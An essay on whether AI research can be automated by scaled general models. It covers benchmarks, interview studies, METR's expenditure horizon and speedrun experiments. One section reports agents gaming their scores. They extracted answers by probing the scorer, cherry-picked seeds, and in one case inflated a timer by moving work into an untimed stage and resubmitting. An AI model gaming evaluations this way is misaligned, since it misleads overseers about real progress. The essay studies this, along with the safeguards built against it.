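# Whether the work of AI research scientists is reducible to scaled general reasoning

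## The claim that AI research needs only general reasoning

AI research is the work of making AI systems more capable or safer. Researchers think of a change to a model or to its training, build it, run experiments and work out what the results mean. Nearly all of this happens on computers, and AI systems already do part of it. Forecasters disagree about whether AI will do the rest, and much of the disagreement is about which abilities research requires. Some think it takes the same general reasoning as any other skilled desk job, so a system that reasons well enough will be able to do it. Others think that originality, judgment or persistence on an open question is a separate ability, which a system could lack while being excellent at everything else.

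Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known argument that general ability is enough for AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his book-length *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he calls the job of an AI researcher "fairly straightforward, in the grand scheme of things". As he describes it, researchers read the machine learning literature and come up with questions or ideas, implement experiments to test them, interpret the results, and repeat. He thought that if AI progress simply continued on trend, systems could easily match or surpass the best humans at this work by the end of 2027.

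Part of his case is that AI research is virtual, requiring a computer and enough processing power rather than the laboratory a biologist needs. The other part is that past breakthroughs were simple. Layer normalization and batch normalization just add a step that rescales the numbers inside a network. Residual connections replace f(x) with f(x) + x, so that each layer adds a correction to its input. He says the "Chinchilla" revision of how big a model should be for a given computing budget came from fixing an implementation bug in earlier work. If the biggest advances were this simple, ordinary competence should be enough to find the next ones.

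The argument from simple breakthroughs is weaker than it looks. A simple idea can still be hard to find, because there are endless one-line changes to a neural network and most of them do nothing useful. Aschenbrenner himself retells the experience of an intern at a leading AI company who kept suggesting experiments, only for a senior researcher to reply that the result was predictable and the experiments unnecessary. He also quotes the researcher Jason Wei, who thinks people able to get the many details of an experiment right on the first try are 10 to 100 times as good as others. Whatever separates the senior researcher from the intern seems to matter a lot, and "fairly straightforward" describes it poorly.

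Aschenbrenner answers that models could acquire these intuitions by reading the whole literature and training to predict the outcomes of millions of experiments. This may work, but it means training models for research, which is different from claiming that research ability will emerge from general capability alone. He also notes in a footnote that staff at AI companies know this job unusually well and have every incentive to optimize models for it, which again suggests targeted training. He concedes that the last 10% of the job may be particularly hard to automate, though he expects this to delay automation by only a couple of years.

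Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark makes a later version of the case that concedes more. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) describes a field that advances mostly by scaling up part of a working system, seeing what breaks, finding an engineering fix and scaling again. Ideas like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come along only occasionally. Clark thinks AI can already automate much of the engineering, perhaps all of it, and that nobody yet knows how much of the research it can automate. He doesn't think AI can invent radical new ideas yet, but he argues that it may not need to, because the field could keep advancing without them, only more slowly.

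### Models, scaling and agents

The systems in question are general-purpose models, which developers train on broad data and many kinds of task instead of building them for one field. Scaling means making a model more capable with more computation and data, and developers do it at three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training makes the model more likely to produce what scored well. This is easiest when a computer can do the scoring with little computation. It is harder to apply to research, because a program can check whether code runs but not whether an idea was worth having. The third stage is use, when the model can do more computation to reason before it answers.

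An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. The software around it, which supplies the tools, memory and instructions, is the scaffold (or "harness"). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) shows that the choice of scaffold can make a large difference to a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is one of ARC Prize's tests built from unfamiliar puzzles. Its puzzles are small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. One scaffold let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With it the model scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at maximum, which is scaling at the moment of use, although it scored 35.2% with no reasoning at all, higher than at low effort. Another scaffold preserved the model's earlier reasoning between moves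 and condensed long histories. With that one the model scored 98.0% at low effort and 99.9% at its best setting. Someone who had seen only the lower scores might well have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

### Kannegieter's reply and how it has aged

Trent Kannegieter, then a chief of staff at the machinery company Blue River Technology, responded to Aschenbrenner's essay two months after it came out, in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024). He argues that the supposedly straightforward steps all require context, common sense and abstract reasoning, because research keeps producing situations that no training data covers. He also argues that language models match patterns without learning the underlying rules, and cites several failures as evidence, most of which look different now.

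The best score on the original ARC puzzles was 43% in July 2024, against a human average of 84%. By November 20, 2026, ARC Prize had published results showing the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5% on that test and above 90% on its harder successor. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By November, several models were close to 100%.

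His complaint that models fail when someone asks for a "simple adjustment" to code also does not hold for later models. Clark notes that the best score on SWE-Bench, a test made from real software issues, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026.

The evidence from arithmetic is more mixed. Kannegieter pointed out that GPT-4 never got above 10% accuracy once numbers reached five digits. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal check, found no model that could multiply two nine-digit numbers, but a June 2026 update found three that got every problem right, including that one. Kannegieter's figure is therefore out of date, but accuracy still dropped as the numbers grew. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy through eight-digit multiplication and that every model tested failed at 15 digits.

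Kannegieter's example of reversal has held up best. A model that learns "A is B" in training often cannot answer what B is. He wrote that neither extra data nor a different model size helped. That is no longer quite right, since Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success at reversal from near zero to 50% by changing its training data. But other fixes may be shallower than they look. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that improve reversal and found signs that the models store the two directions separately rather than as a single fact.

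The remaining problem is that current models still hallucinate, which means they confidently make false statements. Kannegieter's worry about this applies directly to research, because an agent that invents a result and then builds further experiments on it soon has a project full of fabrications.

Most of Kannegieter's evidence that scaled models can't handle abstraction no longer holds. Anyone making that argument today needs new examples, and the history of ARC-AGI-3 is a reason not to rely on them too heavily. But these results don't show that models can do research, because puzzles and arithmetic were only ever proxies for it. ARC Prize itself says that its games have fixed, closed-ended rules and that it is still exploring how to test open-ended innovation.

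Kannegieter also objects, independently of any model's score, that much expertise is not written down. Experts often know the answer to a question but have never recorded it, and sometimes they couldn't put what they know into words. A model that learns from text will miss this knowledge. It might still get some of it from a company's internal records or by running its own experiments, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on what research consists of from day to day.

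### What AI researchers do

In *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen of the research group Epoch AI reports hour-long interviews with eight researchers and engineers, four of whom had experience developing large language models. Their descriptions of their work fell into six areas. Four make up the main research loop, and the other two, studying other people's work and communicating with colleagues, run alongside it.

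| Area | Task | Examples | Prospects for automation, as of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning | Choosing a research direction, ideas for improving a system | Harder |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning | Experiment plans, adapting ideas, setting priorities | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering | Writing a first version, trying a change to a model's design | Easier |
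| Designing experiments | Performance engineering | Making code faster, improving a dataset | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Debugging | Reproducing an error, finding its cause, fixing it | Easier |
| Running experiments | Organizing training across many machines | Allocating computers, tracking down hardware faults | Unclear |
| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Checking logs, resolving errors | Easier |
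| Analyzing results | Interpretation | Deciding whether a result supports the hypothesis, working out why a system behaves as it does | Harder |

Aschenbrenner's steps are all here, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes much the same pipeline two years later. But his summary leaves out that some interpretation happens during the coding. A researcher who hits a bug or a strange result halfway through coding an experiment has to form and test hypotheses about the cause before going on. One participant argued that, for work nobody has done before, writing the code yourself and seeing every decision is part of how you later understand what went wrong. If that is right, "engineering" and "research" are less distinct than Clark's version of the argument requires.

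The interviews also suggest that researchers spend most of their time on engineering and debugging and set aside little for planning and choosing hypotheses, which six of the eight participants stressed are extremely important. One participant had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, a way for a model to relate the parts of its input to one another with less computation. Another guessed that debugging, broadly defined, was about 70% of coding time. An AI system could take over more than half of a researcher's hours while a person still made the choices that determine whether the project was worth doing.

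Owen gives Kannegieter some support on unrecorded knowledge. One participant said that much of the job was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical paper would never mention. Another described reverse-engineering the design of AI chips to write faster code for them.

All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation. The obstacles they named were reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. Reliability is a subtler problem in research than in most software work. If an agent tries a method from a paper and reports failure, nobody can tell whether the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake until someone checks. The predictions deserve little weight now, because they came from only eight people with rough impressions of systems from the GPT-4 period. Their account of the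 work itself should have aged better, and they disagreed much less about what the obstacles were than about when AI would overcome them.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that AI research needs only general reasoning can mean at least three things, and people often switch between them when arguing about it. The *same-operations reading* is that research consists of the same mental operations as other cognitive work, only longer or harder. The *transfer reading* is that general training raises research ability without any training aimed at research. The *replacement reading* is that scaled general models will be good enough at every part of research to do the whole job.

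Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes the same operations as multiplying two small ones: multiplying digits, adding and carrying. This makes it a strong case for the same-operations reading. Yet the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that small models under standard training stayed below 1% accuracy on four-digit multiplication, and that scaling them from two layers to twelve did not help. According to a companion article from the university, one targeted change then raised the two-layer model's accuracy to 99%. These models were tiny, and large general-purpose models now do such multiplication easily, so the case shows only that a skill doesn't automatically transfer between tasks that use the same operations.

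Now suppose that transfer does happen. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long and to write just the answer. Bigger models generally did better than smaller ones, which is what the transfer reading predicts. But accuracy still fell with length for every model that worked without running code. Most of the mistakes were slips in the familiar schoolbook procedure. Either the model lined the digits up wrongly, or it mishandled a close carry, meaning a column that summed to 9 or 10. The carrying slips looked like independent accidents. If a model errs on each close carry with probability *p*, and a sum contains *n* of them, then

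$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-p)^n.$$

With *p* at 1%, a sum with 5 close carries comes out right 95% of the time, and one with 70 comes out right about half the time. If *p* falls to 0.1%, the sum with 70 comes out right 93% of the time, but one with 700 comes out right only about half the time. Each general improvement helps, so the transfer claim holds in this example, but the replacement claim fails because someone who needs very long sums to be right every time still can't hand over the job.

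When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually computed the sum with a short program, and most of the errors disappeared. The remaining errors came from failing to use the tool or miscopying its output. Whether a model can replace a person may therefore depend on the scaffold as well as the model. Research also differs from a long sum because people notice and repair their errors along the way, which the formula does not account for. How well models can do this affects their time horizon, the length of task they can complete at a given success rate.

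Different observations would count against each reading. The same-operations reading would be less plausible if a model matched experts on equally long and open-ended projects in law or engineering, knew the AI literature and had the right tools, but still did badly at AI research. That would suggest AI research contains something the other work lacks. A model that does badly at AI research because it loses track of long projects in any field would not be evidence for this.

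The transfer reading would be less plausible if successive models improved on general tests but not at research, or if only models trained on research tasks improved at research. This is hard for outsiders to check without knowing what the models were trained on, and Aschenbrenner's footnote is a good reason to suspect that companies do train for research. If they do, a rising research score is weak evidence for transfer.

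One part of the job is enough to refute the replacement reading if each new generation of models falls short of the required standard at it and research cannot be done without it. The second condition matters for Clark's version, because Clark allows that models may be weak at originality and bets that the field can manage without much of it.

On this classification, Aschenbrenner and Kannegieter disagree less about what research requires than about what models can do. Context, common sense and abstraction are general abilities, and Kannegieter never says that research requires a special faculty. He seems to accept that research uses the same operations as other reasoning, but he denies that scaling supplies those operations.

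### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a larger set of interviews, held with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced language models, and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits. The researchers were divided when asked whether there was already a fairly clear path to AI that contributes meaningfully to frontier AI development, or whether large obstacles remained.

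Frontier-lab staff mostly saw a clear path. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. One exception was a professor who pictured research as an enormous search through design choices and saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work. One frontier-lab scientist made the optimistic case in terms close to the transfer reading, saying that a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D".

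The split is hard to interpret because affiliation is correlated with people's experience, prior beliefs and incentives. People inside the labs have seen first-hand how earlier doubts about AI turned out wrong, and that is real evidence. They also tend to have joined because they already believed, and their employers have investors to impress. Academics told the interviewers that their culture rewards skepticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot.

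The sample can't separate them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. Ten of the 25 came through professional contacts or earlier participants' recommendations, and another seven through searches for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", so the group leans towards people who were already thinking about the question. One author developed the coding scheme alone, and no second coder checked agreement. An AI model, Claude, sorted the transcripts into the categories used to compare affiliations. That comparison has seven people in one group and nine in the other, so two or three different answers would change the result. The interviews are also more than a year old, and the field changes quickly.

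The agreement about what will be hard for AI is probably a more reliable finding than the split by employer. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and skeptics, distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Owen's interviewees had made a similar distinction a year earlier. Some called the missing ability creativity, and others called it research taste, which *TasteVal* (2026) defines as deciding which problems and experiments are worthwhile and what to conclude from the results.

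Two participants thought that AI systems can already produce many ideas, and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. A PhD student in the study explained why scaling might not solve this: most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, experts with decades of experience struggle to predict which are which, and models tend to learn what is typical of their data, while the valuable ideas are exceptions.

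## Writing code and improving a measured score

Models are furthest along at writing and improving code, the part of the job that Owen's interviewees expected AI to take over first. Much of this work is a loop in which an agent edits a program, runs it and checks the resulting score. The agent keeps the edit if the score has improved, and otherwise drops it and tries another.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a simple example, the researcher Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" from March 2026. He gave an AI agent one graphics processor (GPU) and a program that trains a small language model for about five minutes. In two days the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by about 11%. *AutoScientists* (2026) uses the same loop of five-minute runs, each scored by a single number,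 but has three teams of agents working at once on the model's architecture, its optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the model) and its training schedule.

Karpathy's agent failed about 97% of the time, and this hardly mattered. In a long sum a single slip spoils the answer, but here a bad edit costs five minutes. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then over *n* tries

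$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With *p* at 3%, a hundred tries give a 95% chance of at least one improvement. Real agents do somewhat worse because their tries tend to be similar, but persistence can still make up for a lot of bad guesses. This works only on a verifiable task, meaning one whose result a program can score quickly. If a person had to spend an hour judging each edit, 700 tries would take months.

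The same score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so nobody has to read the attempts. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) applies this to a contest to train a small language model quickly. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the agent for achieving a short training time. The paper's method rewards the agent's progress per unit of time, and it gets further on the same budget. A high score on this sort of task may come from such reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence for the transfer reading.

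### What an agent's money buys

On RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of AI research problems, agents did better than human experts on small budgets and worse on large ones. A single score at a fixed time limit doesn't show where humans overtake agents, and in July 2026 METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, proposed measuring that point directly. An agent's *expenditure horizon* on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a person make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

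METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in the reinforcement learning example. Contestants use eight GPUs to train a small language model of 124 million parameters until its error on unseen text falls to a fixed level, and the fastest training program wins. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. As recently as 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that agents struggled to reproduce records that people had already set, even with detailed hints.

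To find the horizon, METR first had to estimate the cost of human progress. Two prolific contributors estimated that they had spent 142 hours in total on six of their records. Those records gave a combined speedup of 9.8%, so each 1% took roughly 14 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates because they were lower than what the contributors had reported. The raised estimates came to about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

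METR then gave six models one long run each, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. A run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including GPU time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final programs. This is a common problem when keeping the best of many noisy measurements. An agent that tries several hundred useless edits and keeps the fastest will see an apparent gain of about three standard deviations of the noise.

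The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest, meaning that after spending $3,300 it had gained about 1.3%, the same as people achieve for that money. It had gained only about 1.5% by the end of its run, so the remaining spending added very little. METR estimates the total human effort on the speedrun at about $250,000 and concludes that agents working alone had made little difference to the speedrun's progress.

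The dollar figures depend heavily on the price of human labour. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR argues that the size of the agent's gain is steadier than the horizon, which is only partly right. Dividing each horizon by the price of a 1% gain gives the speedup at which the agent and a person are equal, which is 0.12% at the low price, 1.3% at METR's own estimate and 1.4% at the high price. The gain therefore barely changes if human progress costs more than METR estimates, but falls sharply if it costs much less.

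Human progress probably costs more. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over the year, which METR left out. It also left out what people spent on GPUs, although experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs. Both omissions make the agents look worse than they are.

The quality of the edits supports the opposite conclusion. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted edits that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest were brittle tricks, such as stopping as soon as the error reached the target. The maintainer's favorite edit was a faster way of loading training data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying the timings in its own logs.

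### Why a second run adds less

If an agent beats a person at $1,000, it seems that running it ten times should beat the person at $10,000. Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, explain why it may not. They picture an algorithm as a tree and each possible improvement as an apple. People can reach the whole tree. An agent picks faster but can only reach the lowest apples, a share $\lambda$ of the total. Let $x_H$ and $x_A$ be the money spent on people and on agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ the rates at which they find apples. The share of apples left on the tree is then

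$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}.$$

The agent's spending appears only in the term for the low apples, so no amount of it affects the others.

Suppose the tree has 100 apples and the agent can reach 30. For one unit of budget, say $1,000, an agent finds 80% of the apples that are still within its reach, and a person finds 10% of all the apples still on the tree. Starting from a full tree, each picks the following totals alone:

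| Budget | Apples picked by the agent | Apples picked by the person |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 24.0 | 10.0 |
| $2,000 | 28.8 | 19.0 |
| $3,000 | 29.8 | 27.1 |
| $4,000 | 30.0 | 34.4 |
| $5,000 | 30.0 | 41.0 |

The agent's first $1,000 buys 24 apples and its second buys about five, because only six were left within reach. The person catches up at about $3,400, which is the expenditure horizon in this example. But it would be a mistake to keep paying the agent until then. Someone who can hire both should switch when the next dollar buys as much from a person as from the agent. Setting the two returns equal gives the amount to spend on the agent:

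$$\bar{x}_A = \frac{1}{r_A}\ln\frac{\lambda(r_A-r_H)}{(1-\lambda)r_H}.$$

Here that is only about $1,100. By then the agent has picked 25 apples, which would have cost about $2,700 in human labour. An expenditure horizon can therefore be well above the amount worth spending.

The model also predicts how a limit on reach would appear in data. An agent with limited reach would improve the score quickly and then stall, however large its budget, whereas a slow agent able to find every kind of improvement would keep removing the same fraction of whatever remained. A second copy of the limited agent, starting from the first one's result, would find little, but a person starting there would keep improving it at the usual rate. A stronger AI model would make a fresh jump and then stall too.

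METR's results fit this only loosely. Gains diminished steeply, but the newer models kept gaining roughly the same amount with each doubling of spending, into the thousands of dollars. The results don't yet show a ceiling, though a $10,000 run may be too short to tell one from a slow climb. Cunningham and Shetty are also imprecise about how far agents can get, putting it at about a week of professional labour in one place and around a month in another.

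The model also assumes that every apple is on the tree from the start, whereas in research one discovery often makes others possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) gives an example. It describes two agents, one running GPT-5.5 and the other Opus 4.7, that spent two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. After the agents had made about 10,000 runs between them, Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. But the agents needed new human records to keep improving, and Opus 4.7's winning recipe drew heavily on a method that a human contributor had just published.

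### What newer models changed

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR's runs left out Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers all three and reports 153 runs by 18 models on the version that counts steps, this time without internet access. The agents began with a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54%, Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

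Fable 5 also kept improving for much longer than the apple-picking picture would suggest for a model with a low reach. According to Prime Intellect's leaderboard, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, it had reached 3,010 steps after a day, and its best run lasted 8.7 days and 811 experiments. About half of its progress came after the first day.

The ranking is approximate. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, and GPT-5.5's best run lasted barely a day. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. That is enough to make the order of neighbouring models in the table uncertain, but not enough to account for the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The choice of scaffold mattered less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. *Prime Agent* (2026) found that the scaffold's effect on final speedrun records was small compared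 with the noise.

Closing 82% of this gap is also easier than gaining the same amount at the frontier. Prime Intellect's agents started well behind the human record, which let them progress by finding improvements similar to ones people had already made. METR's agents started from the record. Prime Intellect cites another test, Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents given about 2.7 days recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months.

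METR's price of $2,500 per 1% improvement assumes regular progress, and no single contribution in the period it studied cut the time by more than 8%. On October 28, 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a cut in the record since then, from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, achieved by giving the model hints looked up from short sequences of text. This was a larger proportional improvement than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. METR's method works well enough for the months between such jumps, but it can't measure the value of being able to make one.

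### When agents exploit the score

The most impressive comparison with people comes from alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. It is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score was the "performance gap recovered",

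$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher's score}},$$

where the ceiling is what the strong student achieves when it trains on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the bad supervision cost nothing.

The task was to judge which of two chat responses people would prefer, and both models were small enough that each training run took less than two hours. Two of the authors spent seven days on the problem and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

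The comparison favored the agents. The human researchers tuned four methods from earlier papers, while the agents could devise their own and had far more working hours. People also gave each agent a different research direction to start from, which sped up progress considerably. Even so, the gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is large, and these advantages are unlikely to explain all of it.

More seriously, the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next. Others extracted the correct answers from the scoring system by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. With *N* questions that each have two possible answers, *N* + 1 submissions would reveal every answer, though the agents did this only for the five they were least sure of.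 On a coding dataset, where the student was supposed to learn from its weak teacher which programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten across hundreds of hours.

The 0.97 is therefore probably too high, and how well the ideas work elsewhere is better evidence. Wen and colleagues tested two of the ideas on mathematics and coding datasets that the agents had not optimized for. The best idea worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they adapted the idea poorly and that it might still work, but so far the agents' success has been shown only on small models.

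This problem doesn't seem to go away in stronger models. In a 2026 test, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts at the CIFAR speedrun, where the goal is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one GPU as fast as possible. Fable 5, the most capable of the three, was the only one to beat the record of 1.98 seconds. It reached 1.83 seconds, a gain of 7.6%, by training on shrunken images first. But the timer that the agents worked against had shown a gain of 22%, and Fable 5 had also done the most to inflate its score. It had moved work into a setup stage that the timer ignored, resubmitted programs in the hope of landing on a faster machine, and paused for a minute beforehand so that the GPU could cool. It used the word "genuine" only for its real speedups, so it seems to have distinguished them from the inflated gains.

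### How much of AI research has a score

METR expects several kinds of frontier research to be easy to verify, including improvements to post-training (the training that follows pretraining), scaffolds, prompts, and the efficiency of running models. *Athanor* (2026) supports this for post-training. Its agents carried out post-training from start to finish using public data, for about $12,000 in GPU time and model use. The approach should extend to any behaviour that a program can score. Once the agents could execute their plans smoothly, the clearest limit was the lack of diversity in their ideas.

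Pretraining is harder, because finding out whether a change helps may require a full-sized run that costs millions of dollars. At $1 million a try, Karpathy's 700 tries would have cost $700 million. Researchers therefore test changes on small models and hope that the gains carry over. They sometimes do. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun invented an optimizer called Muon, which developers later used to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. But the gains from the weak-to-strong idea did not carry over to Sonnet 4. A score on a small model measures progress only to the extent that the small model behaves like the large one, and someone has to judge when it does.

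Other parts of the job, such as choosing a research direction or working out why a system behaves as it does, have no obvious score. Owen's interviewees described both of these tasks, along with some that do have a score, such as making code faster or fixing an error that a test can reproduce. Wen and colleagues say that most current alignment research also lacks an obvious score, and they chose their problem partly because it had one.

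Even where a score is possible, people have to build it and keep agents from gaming it. METR watched agents try to cheat on the speedrun over several rounds. It ended up putting the timer in a file the agents couldn't edit and having a protected program calculate the error from the model's raw predictions. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. An expenditure horizon doesn't include the cost of this work, which probably grows with the size of the project, since a larger project offers more ways to raise the score without making the improvement.

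## Producing new research ideas

An agent that works by trial and error still needs ideas to test. The source of those ideas hardly mattered for Karpathy's agent, which could test each one in five minutes. It matters much more when a test takes a lot of time or compute, or when progress depends on a change nobody has thought of.

A language model produces an idea the way it produces any other text, by sampling. At each step it assigns a score $z_i$ to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks token $i$ with probability

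$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how often the less likely tokens come up. Suppose there are only two ways to continue, a familiar one and an odd one, and the familiar one is nine times as likely at temperature 1. At temperature 2 it is only three times as likely, and at temperature 0.5 it is 81 times as likely. Raising the temperature, or simply asking many times, therefore brings out less obvious ideas. It also brings out more nonsense, since most unlikely continuations are unlikely for a good reason.

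### Search guided by a score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve filters out nonsense by testing what the model writes. It keeps a population of programs, each a candidate solution to a problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model "mutates" some of the better programs and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. Only correct programs with high scores return to the population, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which uses the system to speed up computing on encrypted data.

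If the system kept only the best scorers, the population would soon consist of near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve can avoid this by evolving several populations separately. It can also group programs by traits such as length and complexity and keep the best of each group, so that a lower-scoring but unusual program stays in the population long enough for the model to improve it.

Keeping a model's useful changes and building on them can produce a program that the model would practically never write in one attempt. Suppose a better program needs ten particular changes, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of writing each. The chance of getting all ten in a single attempt is one in ten billion. But if every change raises the score by itself, a search that keeps each one as it turns up needs only about a hundred attempts. This fails when the changes help only in combination, because the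 first nine don't raise the score and the search discards them.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is in matrix multiplication. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers that needs 48. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) call this the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in 56 years. They also credit AlphaEvolve with better scheduling in data centers and a faster version of FlashAttention, low-level code that speeds up language models.

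People contribute a good deal to these results. The user writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring rules that would steer the system towards valid solutions. The scoring rules therefore contain part of the idea before the system starts its search.

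Xu and colleagues built a similar system for AI research that also recombines published methods. For a task on designing model architectures, they gave it about 150 notes from 100 papers on efficient alternatives to standard attention. In each round, the system looks up notes related to a few of its earlier attempts. A language model then writes a new program and the motivation for it. After the experiment, another component reads the full logs and writes a short analysis for later rounds.

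Over 1,773 rounds, the system produced 1,350 architectures, 105 of which beat DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline. The best beat it by 0.97 points, nearly three times the gain from recent human improvements. Picking the best of so many candidates tends to overstate its advantage. But designing architectures is a real part of AI research, and the model wrote the designs itself, though it had a hundred human papers to draw on.

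### Typical ideas and valuable ones

The PhD student in Field and colleagues' interviews objected that models learn what is typical of their data, while the valuable ideas are exceptions. Training does push a model towards probable text, and *Athanor*'s agents ran short of different ideas once they could carry out their plans smoothly.

The usual reply is that people recombine old ideas too. *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) opens by saying that an idea is just "a new combination of old elements". If that is right, a model trained on the whole literature should be unusually well placed to produce new ideas.

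This reply is true but settles little, because the objection was that models will keep returning to the obvious combinations. Even if every good idea is a recombination, somebody still has to find the right one. A field with 10,000 published methods has about 50 million pairs, almost all of them useless.

The NanoGPT speedrun is useful for checking both claims because every record comes with its code and a description. A METR researcher, with help from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 by where their ideas came from. Together, the records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup.

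| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speedup | Training time, if applied in this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported: applies a technique directly from a paper or library | Switching to the FlashAttention 3 library | 6.7x | 45 → 6.7 minutes |
| Adapted: changes existing work significantly | Borrowing skip connections from an image model | 3.0x | 6.7 → 2.2 minutes |
| Invented: originated in the speedrun | The Muon optimizer | 1.6x | 2.2 → 1.4 minutes |

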